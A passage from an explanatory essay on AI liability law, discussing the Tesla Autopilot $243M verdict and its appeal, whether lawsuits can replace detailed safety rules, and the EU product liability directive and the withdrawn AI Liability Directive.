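In a motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause and that no car could have prevented the crash in 2019. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the trial judge denied the motion in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support the company and want the court to limit any punitive award to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot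 crash verdict*. The court appears not to have published a ruling by early December.

The victims won without having to explain a neural network's parameters. They criticised three design choices: Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored attention mainly through hands on the wheel, and designed the brakes to respond only to obstacles in the car's lane. Jurors can judge choices like these much as they would a badly placed petrol tank. The verdict is weaker evidence that a victim could prove a defect that existed only in the fitted parameters.

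### Can liability replace detailed rules?

The case for relying on liability is that developers know their systems better than any regulator does. If they have to pay for the harm those systems cause, they have a reason to find the right tests themselves, and legislators don't have to write an accuracy threshold into law.

Liability gives companies a financial reason to prevent injuries only if victims can usually prove their claims. Suppose a test costing €2 million would prevent ten injuries worth €300,000 each. A company that expects to pay for all ten would run the test to avoid €3 million in compensation. If only half the victims can prove their case, the test would save the company only €1.5 million, so it has a financial reason to skip it. The directive's presumptions should help more victims prove their case, but a victim who never learns that software contributed to an injury won't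 sue.

Lawsuits are also slow and may reveal little. Benavides Leon's family waited more than six years for a verdict. In September 2026, Tesla confidentially settled a case about a driver who died when a car on Autopilot hit a fire engine, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Other manufacturers can't learn much from a confidential settlement, even if it compensates the family.

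Liability could also discourage useful features, because a company pays for the deaths its system causes but benefits from the lives it saves only through higher sales. Tesla argues that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others. This argument is less convincing as an objection to the changes the victims proposed, since Tesla could have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads and still offered it on highways.

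The directive doesn't cover many of the harms discussed in earlier sections, such as discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses. An applicant wrongly refused a loan or a job therefore has to use other laws, such as national discrimination law or the GDPR's right to compensation. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make some of these claims easier. The proposal would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

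Even for physical injuries, liability depends on detailed rules. The patient with the insulin pump needed a dose log and test results for both versions, and companies are more likely to have these if a regulator requires them. A product without a logging function is presumed defective only if another law required that function.
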